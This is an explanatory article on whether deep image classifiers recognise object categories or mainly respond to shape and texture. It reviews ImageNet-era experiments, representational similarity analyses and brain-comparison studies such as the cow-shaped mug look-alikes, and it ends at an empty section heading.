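# Do Image Classifiers Recognise Object Categories or Only Respond to Shape?

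## What image classifiers do, and why shape and category are hard to tell apart

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows. Since 2012 most classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn to link pictures to names from many labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but researchers disagree about what in the photographs they respond to. A network that answers "cat" may have grouped the animal with other cats, matched a cat-like outline, or detected fur. Engineers care about the answer because it helps predict when a network will fail. Psychologists and neuroscientists care because many of them use these networks as models of human vision.

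### From pixels to labels

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A deep network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total (replacing negative totals with zero, for example). The last layer produces one score for each label on a list that the designers fixed in advance. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of label *i* is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels *j*, where z_i is the score for label *i*. The label with the highest probability counts as the network's answer.

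To set the weights, the training program compares the network's probabilities for a photograph with the label a person gave it, shifts every weight slightly to make the right label more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. Most networks in this field are trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that the network AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and in 2012 classified 50,000 new ones with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. An error here means that the right label is not among the network's five most probable ones. By 2023 the best networks had an error rate below 1%. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018)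 gives an error rate of about 5.1% for people on the same task.

The fixed list of labels is finer than everyday speech. ImageNet has "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" but no plain "cat", so researchers who want to compare networks with people have to merge labels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), for example, mapped the 1,000 classes onto 16 everyday categories. The list also has no entry for "none of these", so the network spreads its whole probability over the labels it has, whatever the picture. This can make the network look better than it is. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks occasionally beat people at naming objects, and suggested that the short list might be the reason, since a network with no "hat" label cannot answer "hat"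 when shown an iron.

Researchers can also ignore the labels and look at the second-to-last layer, which represents each picture as a long list of numbers. They measure how similar two pictures are for the network by comparing their lists.

### Three types of model

A convolutional network applies small filters across the image and combines their outputs layer by layer. A filter might cover three by three pixels. The network slides it over the whole picture and records how well the pixels at each position match the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to those records, so a unit there depends on five by five pixels of the original image, and this area grows with each layer. Units near the top can in principle relate an ear to a tail on the other side of the picture, though training may not lead them to do so. AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the networks used in most of the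 early tests, are all convolutional networks.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so even patches in opposite corners can affect each other. The common version, ViT-B/16, uses patches 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

A vision-language model trains on images paired with text. CLIP, one of the best known, learned from 400 million captioned pictures (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*). It is trained to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers, and a picture and another picture's caption dissimilar ones. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes candidate descriptions ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and takes the one whose list is most similar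 to the picture's, so the labels are no longer fixed at training. Later vision-language models feed the picture into a language model that writes an answer to a question.

### Category, shape, texture and configuration

A cat's *category* is the kind of thing it is, as distinct from what it looks like, so a shaved cat is still a cat. Its *global shape* is its overall outline and the arrangement of its parts, with a round head at one end of a long body, a tail at the other end and legs below. *Local shape* means contours and parts that fit in a small patch of the image, such as one pointed ear. *Texture* is a surface pattern that repeats across the animal, in this case fur. *Configuration* is the spatial arrangement of the parts, which is lost if someone cuts up a photograph of a cat and shuffles the pieces, even though the ears and paws remain. A *cue* is any property of an image that a person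 or a network could use to name the object, including colour and background.

Texture and local shape are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept that this makes a picture filled with many bottles a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) cite the same experiments but describe the resulting texture bias as a reliance on local shape. Some apparent disagreements in this literature may therefore be only differences in what each team calls texture or shape.

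### Why a high score settles so little

A program that groups animals by kind, one that stores cat outlines, and one that detects cat fur would give nearly the same answers on a test set of ordinary photographs, and so earn nearly the same score. This is because nearly everything in the photographs with the outline of a cat also has a cat's fur and is a cat. The whole field has to work around this confound. Baker and colleagues point out that shape and texture go together so closely in natural images that it is hard to infer from correct answers which of them the network used. Zeman and colleagues make a similar point about shape and category, noting that a network could name objects accurately with layers tuned only to shape.

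Training does not remove the ambiguity, because the training photographs have the same confound. A network that gets "cat" right from the fur has made no error, so training has little to correct. Besides the three candidates, a network can also use an object's surroundings. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhu, Xie and Yuille removed the object from each picture, and networks still named the missing object more often than chance. Kubilius and colleagues suspected that a network failed to recognise a lion on a blank background because the lions in its training pictures stood in savannah.

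A network receives only pixels, so whatever it knows about cats must come from visible properties, as it must for people looking at a photograph. The claim that a network groups by category can mean that its grouping holds up when any single cue changes, so that it puts a hairless cat and a curled-up cat with the other cats but leaves out a cat-shaped cushion. Zeman and colleagues draw a related distinction between a category code that still favours features typical of the category and a more abstract code that does not, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

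### What "recognises the category" can mean

In the plainest sense, a network recognises cats if it gives pictures of cats the right label. Accuracy tests measure this, either on ordinary photographs or on pictures altered so that a cue is missing or suggests the wrong label.

Recognising a category can also refer to how the network represents pictures internally. Its internal states may group cats together despite their different looks, and keep them apart from objects with similar outlines. To test this, researchers need a set of pictures in which shape does not predict category. In a method called representational similarity analysis, they record a layer's response to each picture, measure how similar the responses are for every pair, and check whether those similarities match the pictures' similarity in shape or in category. Zeman and colleagues used this method and left out the final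 softmax step because they wanted to know how the layers arrange the pictures, not how well the network classifies them.

In a stricter sense, recognising a category requires the network to exclude things that only look like members. A cushion with the outline of a cat, and perhaps the fur, should be classified as a cushion. Tests with look-alikes measure this ability, but they are hard to score because a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot answer "not a cat". The tester has to check whether the classifier ranks the object's true label, if the list includes it, above the cat labels.

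A network can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A network that identifies animals by their fur could label every animal photograph correctly and still mislabel every furry cushion. A network's internal grouping may also have little influence on its answers. Baker and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty for shape "the latency problem". A network may hold usable information about shape that other cues outweigh in the final decision, so a failure to answer by shape does not prove that the information is absent. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes how much shape information a network contains from how much that information contributes to its answers.

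### How children extend a new word

Much of the interest in shape comes from research on children. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and told them "This is a dax." The children then had to say which other objects were also daxes. *Known and Novel Noun Extensions* (Yoshida and Smith, 2003) summarises the result: children extended the word to objects of the same shape, even when these were made of metal mesh instead of wood or were a hundred times as large. Developmental psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues concede in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the original experiment would not meet current standards for sample size and statistical power, but after thirty years of further studies they regard the effect as robust. The bias appears at around age two, and the number of words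 a child can say predicts it better than age does.

The dax experiment has the same confound as the photographs. A child who cares only about shape picks the other U, but so does a child who cares about kinds of things and reasons that objects of the same shape probably serve the same purpose. Yoshida and Smith point this out and describe later experiments that separate shape from kind. Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) showed children a picture of a birthday cake, called it a dax, and offered a top hat (similar in shape), a pie (similar in kind) and a birthday present. Three-year-olds chose the hat and five-year-olds the pie. With a word they already knew, even younger children relied on more than shape. Gelman and colleagues (1998) found that two-year-olds were more willing to extend "dog" to a cow than to a chair of similar shape. Shape seems to be a child's first guess about a new word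 rather than the child's idea of a category, which is roughly how Kucker and colleagues put it.

Researchers who study networks have borrowed the term "shape bias" and use it more narrowly. They show a network pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, count the answers that match either one, and define shape bias as the share of those answers that match the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues object that the tests given to children and to networks also differ in the task, since children judged unfamiliar objects and networks had to name familiar ones.

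### The belief that networks assemble shapes

For several years the standard account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels or ears, and later layers combine parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

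Several studies supported this belief. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to see what drives a unit. The method keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards to produce a pattern of pixels. Early layers gave bars and edges, and later layers often gave recognisable parts of objects. Kubilius and colleagues added behavioural evidence, including an experiment with nine invented shapes that varied independently in overall proportions and in whether their features were spiky, smooth or cube-like. People and the upper layers of convolutional networks grouped the shapes by their features, while simpler vision programs grouped them by how much their pixels overlapped. Ritter and colleagues (2017) reported that networks matched new objects by shape more than by colour.

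This evidence was weaker than it looked. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) observes that the visualisations tend to emphasise the edges in the input image, and a picture made of edges will look like a shape whether or not the network relied on shape. A preference for shape over colour does not show a preference for shape over texture. Sensitivity to shape also does not show that a network recognises categories. When Kubilius and colleagues separated the two, they found information about category only "to a limited extent".

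Geirhos and colleagues list several contrary findings. Networks still classified pictures after researchers had scrambled them into texture, destroying the global shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but drop the texture. Baker and colleagues also cite Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make several networks misclassify it, although the object's global shape stayed the same. This last result is weaker evidence than the others, because it shows only that an intact shape does not guarantee the right answer, and shape could still play some part.

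Brendel and Bethge built convolutional networks called BagNets that cannot relate distant parts of a picture. Each unit takes input from only a small square, and the network adds up the evidence from the squares. Geirhos and colleagues report that the right ImageNet label was among such a network's top five 70.0% of the time with squares of 9 by 9 pixels, 80.3% with 17 by 17, and 86.4% with 33 by 33, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no such limit. A 9-by-9 square can hold a bit of fur or the tip of an ear but never a whole cat, so most of ImageNet can be solved without global shape. ResNet-50 may well still use global shape, since it can combine distant regions. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered with the shape, while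 the four convolutional networks in the test mostly answered with the texture.

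## Pictures in which shape and category vary independently

A picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin sets one part of an animal's appearance against another, so it cannot show whether a network groups things by kind. Zeman and colleagues tested this more directly, using photographs in which an object's shape gives no clue to its category. They ran the photographs through four convolutional networks and measured which photographs each layer represented similarly. They concluded that the networks represent category independently of shape, much as the human visual system does.

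### Two sets of photographs

The team used pictures from two earlier brain-scanning experiments. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2019) describes the smaller collection, set A, which has 32 greyscale photographs without backgrounds. There are eight in each of four groups: pets such as a guinea pig (rounded animals), insects and similar creatures such as a slug (elongated animals), vegetables such as a squash (rounded, not animals) and tools such as a wooden spoon (elongated, not animals). Knowing whether an object is rounded or elongated therefore doesn't help in guessing whether it is an animal.

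Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations*, built set B from 54 greyscale photographs. It has one picture for each combination of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools) and nine types of shape. The round group, for example, contains one picture from each category. They also added together the nine pictures in each category, and the six blends suggested that the categories had no distinctive overall shape.

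Zeman and colleagues checked the sets with a much simpler program than a neural network. The program measures how strongly edges of each orientation and size occur in different regions of a picture, then uses these measurements to draw a linear boundary between groups of pictures. For set A, they fitted the boundary between animals and other things on the elongated pictures and tested it on the rounded ones, and vice versa. In set A, the program got shape right 87.5% of the time and category 37.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50% for either. In set B, it got shape right 69% of the time and category 10% of the time, when guessing would give about 17% for category.

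The check makes it unlikely that the coarse layout of the pictures reveals their category. It is less informative about finer cues, because the program learned from only 16 pictures in set A and 30 in set B, while the networks had already been trained on more than a million photographs, many of them of furry animals.

### Representational similarity analysis with four pictures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a network groups pictures by shape or by category, using only the pictures of the guinea pig, the squash, the slug and the wooden spoon. She runs each picture through the network and records the activation of every unit in the layer. For each pair of pictures, she computes the correlation between the two lists of activations and subtracts it from 1. The result is 0 if the layer responded to both pictures with the same pattern, and 1 if the patterns were unrelated.

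Four pictures make six pairs. The researcher also lists the differences expected if only shape mattered, with 0 for two pictures of the same shape and 1 for two of different shapes, and makes a similar list for category. Researchers usually arrange each list as a square grid, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for every picture. The last column below contains invented numbers for a layer.

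| Pair | Shape difference | Category difference | Difference in the layer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| guinea pig, squash | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| guinea pig, slug | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| guinea pig, wooden spoon | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| squash, slug | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| squash, wooden spoon | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| slug, wooden spoon | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last step is to correlate the layer's column with each of the other two. Zeman and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares only the order of the numbers. In the example, the layer correlates with shape at 0.83 and with category at 0, so the layer seems to carry no information about category.

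The layer's low correlation with category is misleading. Among the four pairs of pictures that differ in shape, the layer represents the two pairs from the same category (guinea pig and slug, squash and spoon) as more alike than the two pairs from different categories. The correlation does not reflect this because the shape and category columns themselves correlate at −0.5. With only one picture of each combination, two pictures of the same shape always differ in category, so a layer that follows shape will necessarily correlate poorly with category.

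A partial correlation corrects for the overlap. If r(LC) is the correlation between layer and category, r(LS) between layer and shape, and r(SC) between shape and category, the partial correlation of the layer with category is

(r(LC) − r(LS) × r(SC)) / √((1 − r(LS)²) × (1 − r(SC)²)).

For the invented layer this gives 0.85 instead of 0.

Using more pictures also reduces the problem. Set A has eight pictures of each combination, which make 496 pairs, 112 of which share both shape and category. The 0-and-1 columns correlate at only −0.03. In set B, which has one picture per combination but many more combinations, they correlate at −0.14.

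The published analysis replaced the zeros and ones with human judgements. Volunteers arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, once by shape and once by meaning. Sixteen people arranged set B, and their shape and category judgements were practically unrelated (ρ = 0.006). Only four people arranged set A, and their shape and category judgements correlated at 0.48, even though the design had made shape and category almost independent. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations throughout for set A.

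### From the first layer to the last

The four networks were CaffeNet (an eight-layer version of AlexNet), VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. To test which correlations were larger than expected by chance, the team shuffled the picture labels 1,000 times and recomputed the correlations each time.

Most networks already represented shape in the first layer, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 in set A and 0.24 to 0.36 in set B. In set B, the correlation with shape rose through the middle layers and fell near the end. The correlation with category stayed at or below the chance threshold through most of each network, then rose in the last few layers and was highest in the final one. This rise in category occurred in all four networks and with both sets of pictures, and is the study's best evidence that training on object names leads networks to represent more than shape.

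The final layer still held a good deal of shape information:

| Network | Set A: shape | Set A: category | Set B: shape | Set B: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Shape has a higher correlation than category in four of the eight comparisons, so the networks added some information about category to a representation that still followed shape. (The paper's text gives the lowest category correlation in set A as 0.34, but its table of results gives 0.22 for ResNet-50.)

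Zeman and colleagues also describe shape and category as following opposite trends across the layers, but the two trends differed significantly in only three of the eight cases. This may be a weakness of the test, which fitted a straight line through all the layers and could easily miss a rise confined to the last few.

Kubilius and colleagues had already tested three of the four networks on set B. They found that the networks' match with category was "much weaker" than their match with shape, even when they kept only the 23 objects that had their own ImageNet label. Zeman and colleagues say they reproduced the earlier correlations for these networks, but in their table VGG-19 and GoogLeNet match category better than shape. They do not explain the discrepancy. It may arise partly because Kubilius and colleagues compared the networks with how well people agree with one another, and by that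 measure the networks' match with shape was nearly as good as it could be.

Kubilius and colleagues did find one sign that GoogLeNet responded to category. When they plotted its responses so that similar pictures lay close together, natural and man-made objects separated almost perfectly, including objects the network had not been trained to name. ImageNet's labels don't group guitars with flutes, but the team guessed that training photographs often show several instruments at once, which could lead the network to group them. Man-made things also tend to have smooth surfaces and straight edges, so the network could have separated them from natural things without any information about what they are for.

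### The comparison with the human brain

Zeman and colleagues applied the same analysis to brain scans of people looking at the pictures, 15 people for set A and 14 for set B. They compared V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, with the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds differently to animals and to other objects. From V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, the match with shape fell from 18% to 10% in set A, and the match with category rose from −6% to 40%. In set B, shape fell from 18% to 4% and category rose from 1% to 6%, but category was not significantly higher than shape at the front.

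When Zeman and colleagues compared the scans directly with the networks, the front of the ventral temporal cortex matched the final layer best in every network, while V1 always matched an earlier layer best. For V1, this was the third layer in CaffeNet and a layer in the forties in ResNet-50. They concede that much of the strong match in set A came from shape, but when they controlled statistically for the shape ratings, the last three layers of every network still matched the front region.

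This comparison supports the idea that networks and brains process the pictures in a similar order. It is less informative about category, because a network and a brain could both separate a guinea pig from a squash by its fur or its eyes. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, distinguished how clearly an animal shows typical animal features, which they estimated with convolutional networks, from how much people perceive it as an agent. The two factors explained separate parts of the response to animals in ventral temporal cortex. A network may therefore share this region's sensitivity to how animals look, but not the part of its response that depends on agency.

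### Grouping pets without grouping animals

The eight pictures per combination in set A reduce the built-in correlation between shape and category, but they create another problem. A layer could group the pictures into pets, insects, vegetables and tools and do nothing else. It would treat a guinea pig and a slug as no more alike than a guinea pig and a spoon, so nothing in it would correspond to "animal". Its differences would still correlate at 0.56 with the 0-and-1 category column, because two pets are also two animals. They would also correlate at 0.56 with shape.

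Removing shape statistically does not help, because it raises the imaginary layer's category score to about 0.7. The real networks scored between 0.22 and 0.42 on category in set A. These scores came from human ratings, so they are not strictly comparable, but the same thing could have happened, since people presumably also put pets close to other pets. Set B does not have this flaw, because any two of its pictures from the same category differ in shape. It is therefore more convincing, although its category correlations are modest.

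A simple remedy is to use the elongated pictures to learn the difference between animals and other things, then test it on the rounded ones. Ritchie and Op de Beeck did this with their brain scans, and the learned difference also held for the rounded pictures. Zeman and colleagues did it with the simple image descriptors but reported no such test for the network layers.

### What removing shape leaves behind

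A partial correlation removes the effect of shape only to the extent that the ratings measured it. For set A the ratings came from four people, whose shape and category judgements had a correlation of 0.48. This may be because animals are more alike in shape than the labels "elongated" and "rounded" indicate, since guinea pigs and beetles both have heads and legs. If so, the category result may include local shape that the ratings only partly captured. Alternatively, the raters may have let their knowledge of what the objects were influence their judgements of shape, in which case the correction may have removed some real category information.

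Another gap is that nobody rated the photographs for texture. They had no colour or background, but the guinea pig kept its fur. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, show how to deal with this, though they tested people and not networks. They matched each of eight animals with a non-living object of similar shape, such as a snake with a rope. To measure how alike two objects look, they timed how quickly volunteers found the odd one out in a grid of sixteen pictures, fifteen of one object and one of the other. A long search means that the objects look alike. Separate groups of volunteers did the same search with outline drawings and with circular patches cut from inside the objects, which kept most of the texture but removed the outline.

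Outline and texture together accounted for nearly all the overall visual similarity. A snail looked no more like a snake than like a rope, so the animals did not just resemble one another. Yet when Proklova and colleagues removed the effects of outline and texture from brain scans of 17 people, two areas of the visual cortex still responded differently to animals and objects. They accept that some visual differences may have remained. Eyes, for instance, might play little part in a quick search but matter once a person has recognised an animal.

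A second experiment gave the opposite result. In the thesis *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain*, Proklova (2017) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and found no category information left after she removed visual similarity. She suggests that this method is less sensitive to category than brain scanning is. So even for people, the evidence for a category code independent of appearance depends on the measurement method, and the evidence for networks comes from a study with fewer controls.

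When Kubilius and colleagues gave the networks only black silhouettes of the objects in set B, the correlations with category were about as high as before. Silhouettes have no surface texture, so the networks must have got this information from the contour, and texture is not the main concern for this set. The objects within each of the nine shape groups match only roughly in shape, and small bumps and notches along the edge can still distinguish a fish from a tool of similar proportions. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the networks represent category independently of shape, unless "shape" means only the overall form that people rated. Zeman and colleagues come close to this narrower meaning at the end of their paper, where they write that category is independent of "low-level shape".

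### Which kind of shape

The narrower claim leaves open what networks treat as shape. After testing the nine spiky, smooth and cube-like shapes, Kubilius and colleagues tested 36 letters from six invented fonts. Eight people arranged the letters by similarity, and the networks matched their arrangement as closely as the differences between people allowed. Simple vision programs captured only how much the letters' pixels overlapped.

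In another experiment the team used 22 geometric solids, each with two altered versions. One version changed a property that stays visible from almost any angle, such as whether the solid is straight or curved. The other changed only a measurement, such as how strongly the solid curves. People see the first kind of change as larger even when it alters the pixels no more than the second. The networks' responses mostly followed the same pattern, but the networks were poor at telling a straight axis from a curved one, which people do reliably.

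If networks are sensitive to such features, a picture set has to control for them before any remaining effect can be attributed to category. Neither of Zeman and colleagues' sets does so fully. In set A, "shape" means elongated or rounded, regardless of orientation, while in set B it depends more on which part of the picture the object covers. The team uses this difference to explain why the match with shape dropped more in the final layers for set B. Pixel overlap in set B also agrees closely with the shapes people perceive, and even the simple programs matched the shape ratings. However, those programs showed no category structure, and neither did an older type of layered vision model. Extracting the category information in set B therefore takes a network like the ones tested, even if that information comes from the contour.

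### From similarity to answers

Representational similarity analysis shows how a layer arranges pictures, but not all the information it contains. Kubilius and colleagues point out that a very simple program could learn to sort the nine objects into spiky, smooth and cube-like ones, even though its own measure of similarity groups them differently. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (2013) reports a similar result from the visual cortex of monkeys. The neurons' responses did not form one cluster for animals and another for other objects, yet a classifier trained on those responses could tell the two apart better than chance. The low category correlations in the networks' early and middle layers therefore show that category has little influence on which pictures those layers represent similarly, but the layers may still contain information about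 category.

A positive correlation can also mislead, because some similarities come from a network's architecture rather than its training. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 64 abstract shapes to compare trained networks with untrained copies that had random weights. The early layers matched recordings from monkey neurons about equally well with or without training, and training made a clear difference only in deeper layers. The shape information that Zeman and colleagues found in the first layer may likewise depend little on training. Their category result is less open to this objection because it appears so late in the network, but they did not test untrained networks to rule it out.

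Zeman and colleagues also did not check which labels the networks gave their pictures. In the final layer, the similarity between two pictures depends on the scores of all 1,000 labels, but the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Two animals can have similar scores overall because many animal labels get slightly higher scores for both, and the network may still call one of them a teapot.

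Ritchie and Op de Beeck raise the same issue about the brain, since a person may not use the information that a researcher can extract from a region. They measured how far the brain's response to each picture lay from the boundary between animals and other things. They expected people to sort a picture faster if its response lay far from the boundary. In an area that responds to objects, this held for animals, with a correlation of −0.58 between distance and response time, but the correlation was only −0.12 for other objects. A similar test for networks would check whether the pictures that a layer groups most firmly with animals are also the ones that the network labels as animals.

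Both sets are also fairly easy tests, since they contain no objects made to look like something else, such as a cow-shaped mug. All four networks are convolutional, and the newest is from 2015. A vision-language model might group guitars with flutes more strongly than these networks did, because its training captions may include words like "musical instrument" that ImageNet's list lacks. The correlations from 2020 don't show how such a model, or a vision transformer, would arrange the same pictures.

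## Objects that look like one thing and are another

A cow-shaped mug looks like an animal but belongs with other mugs. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used objects of this kind to test whether networks and people respond to what a thing looks like or to what it is. They put together nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and a look-alike, which is the same kind of object made to resemble the animal. One set contains a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another contains a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The cow-shaped mug has the same function, size and material as the ordinary mug, but it also has animal features such as eyes, a mouth and limbs.

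### How networks, people and brains group the look-alikes

The team compared two ways of grouping the 27 pictures. The "object" pattern puts the look-alikes with the ordinary objects, and the "animal" pattern puts them with the animals. The two patterns are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07). The team used representational similarity analysis to compare each pattern with the last layer of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. VGG-19 correlated at 0.73 with the object pattern and −0.04 with the animal pattern, and GoogLeNet at 0.55 and −0.01. Neither network reliably separated the look-alikes from the ordinary objects.

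People who arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity also put the look-alikes closer to the objects than to the animals. Their arrangement correlated at 0.66 with the object pattern and 0.41 with the animal pattern, so the resemblance to animals had some influence too.

Brain scans of 16 people gave the opposite result. In the ventral temporal cortex, responses to the look-alikes were closer to those for animals than to those for ordinary objects. The back of this region matched only the animal pattern, while the front matched both patterns but was closer to the animal one. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) describes the front as no longer matching the object pattern, which disagrees with the original paper. The volunteers' task made no measurable difference. Even in the half of the runs where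 they had to say whether the picture showed a living animal, their visual cortex responded to the cow mug much as it did to a cow.

The object pattern is the correct one if the question is what the thing is, even though studies of this kind often treat similarity to the brain as a mark of success. On the face of it, the two networks separate category from appearance better than part of the human visual system does, and a network that matched the visual cortex more closely would be worse at it.

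### How early the brain groups look-alikes with animals

The brain might group the look-alikes with animals because its visual areas send signals back and forth, while VGG-19 and GoogLeNet pass signals in one direction only. If so, the grouping should build up over time. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*. They showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people and recorded the electrical activity at their scalps with 128 electrodes. For each moment after a picture appeared, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the recording which of two groups the picture belonged to.

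The classifier told look-alikes from ordinary objects about as well as it told animals from ordinary objects, with peaks at 108 and 104 milliseconds respectively. It was much worse at telling look-alikes from animals for most of the period between 80 and 272 milliseconds. The look-alikes did not fall roughly midway between the other two groups until later, when the volunteers' task also began to have an effect.

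Chen and colleagues conclude that the first pass of signals through the visual system already groups look-alikes with animals, so the networks' lack of feedback cannot explain the difference. The timing does make feedback an unlikely main cause, but it may not rule it out. The preference for the animal pattern was most prominent at 160 to 200 milliseconds, which may leave time for some exchange between neighbouring areas.

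### Training a network to group look-alikes with animals

Duyck and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier two, asked what would make a network group the pictures as the visual cortex does. They enlarged the test set to 33 animals, 33 look-alikes and 33 ordinary objects, for a total of 99 pictures, and used AlexNet for most of the experiments. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet correlated at 0.60 with the object pattern and 0.07 with the animal pattern, much like the networks in the 2019 study.

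The team then retrained only the last two layers of this network on a new set of pictures, using one label for ordinary objects and another for animals and look-alikes together. On the 99 test pictures, which it had not seen in training, the retrained network correlated at 0.57 with the animal pattern and 0.16 with the object pattern. With the average distance between two pictures set to 1, the distance between look-alikes and animals fell from 1.18 to 0.53, and the distance between look-alikes and ordinary objects rose from 0.77 to 1.47. When the team instead gave look-alikes the same label as objects, the correlations were 0.70 with the object pattern and 0.13 with the animal pattern.

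These last-layer results show only which label each picture received, because with two output units the correlation between the network's responses to any two pictures is either 1 or −1. Perfect sorting would have given a correlation of 1 with the animal pattern, so the 0.57 means the network still mislabelled some test pictures. The team found the same trends, though weaker, in the layer before.

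The reversal is hardly surprising, since the network learned what it was trained to do. Duyck and colleagues reply that the network could have failed on new pictures, and that its match with the brain was not guaranteed. For the 27 pictures with brain scans, its correlation with the front of the ventral region rose from 0.08 before this training to 0.18 after it. The correlation was 0.11 for the network that learned to treat look-alikes as objects. The improvement is statistically reliable, but the match is still weak.

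### Other possible causes

The team also tested whether a more general difference between people and networks could produce the animal pattern without training on look-alikes. The table gives each network's correlation with both patterns.

| Network | Object pattern | Animal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained with look-alikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
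| Retrained on animals and objects, without look-alikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Trained to rely less on texture | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Trained on more natural categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| With feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |

ImageNet's labels are so narrow that training on them might never have required the networks to form a broad group of animals. Retraining AlexNet to sort pictures into animals and objects did require this, but the look-alikes moved further from the animals. Since this network had only two labels, it must have labelled most of the look-alikes "object". Faces and bodies, to which the human visual cortex is especially sensitive, did not help either.

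Another possibility was that the networks rely too much on texture. The team tested this with an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues had altered so that local texture no longer helped identify the object. This training raises AlexNet's shape bias from about 43% to about 73%. The network still matched the object pattern, and the distance between look-alikes and animals was 1.17, compared with 1.18 for the ordinary AlexNet.

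The next network was trained on Ecoset, a photograph collection with 565 categories chosen because they are concrete and people talk about them often. It behaved much like the original, as did an AlexNet with added feedback connections. The AlexNet was a limited test of feedback, because the team kept the original weights fixed and trained only the new connections, to reconstruct the picture. This left the network little room to learn a different way of grouping things.

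CLIP was the exception, placing the look-alikes midway between animals and objects, at a distance of 1.02 from each. The team also gave the nine original look-alikes to a captioning program built on CLIP, which described the cow mug as "a coffee cup with a cow on it". Seven of the nine captions mentioned both an animal and an object, but by the team's count the program recognised only four of the look-alikes as objects made to look like animals. One caption instead described an owl sitting on a table. The experiment does not show whether language caused the change, because CLIP also differs from AlexNet in its training pictures and training task.

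Duyck and colleagues conclude that direct experience with look-alikes is the most likely source of the human tendency, since children encounter cuddly toys and picture-book animals early, often before the real ones. They accept that evolution could have produced the same tendency, because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Their experiments show that training on look-alikes is enough to produce the animal pattern in a network, but they cannot show that children acquire it this way.

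### Two explanations for the networks' grouping

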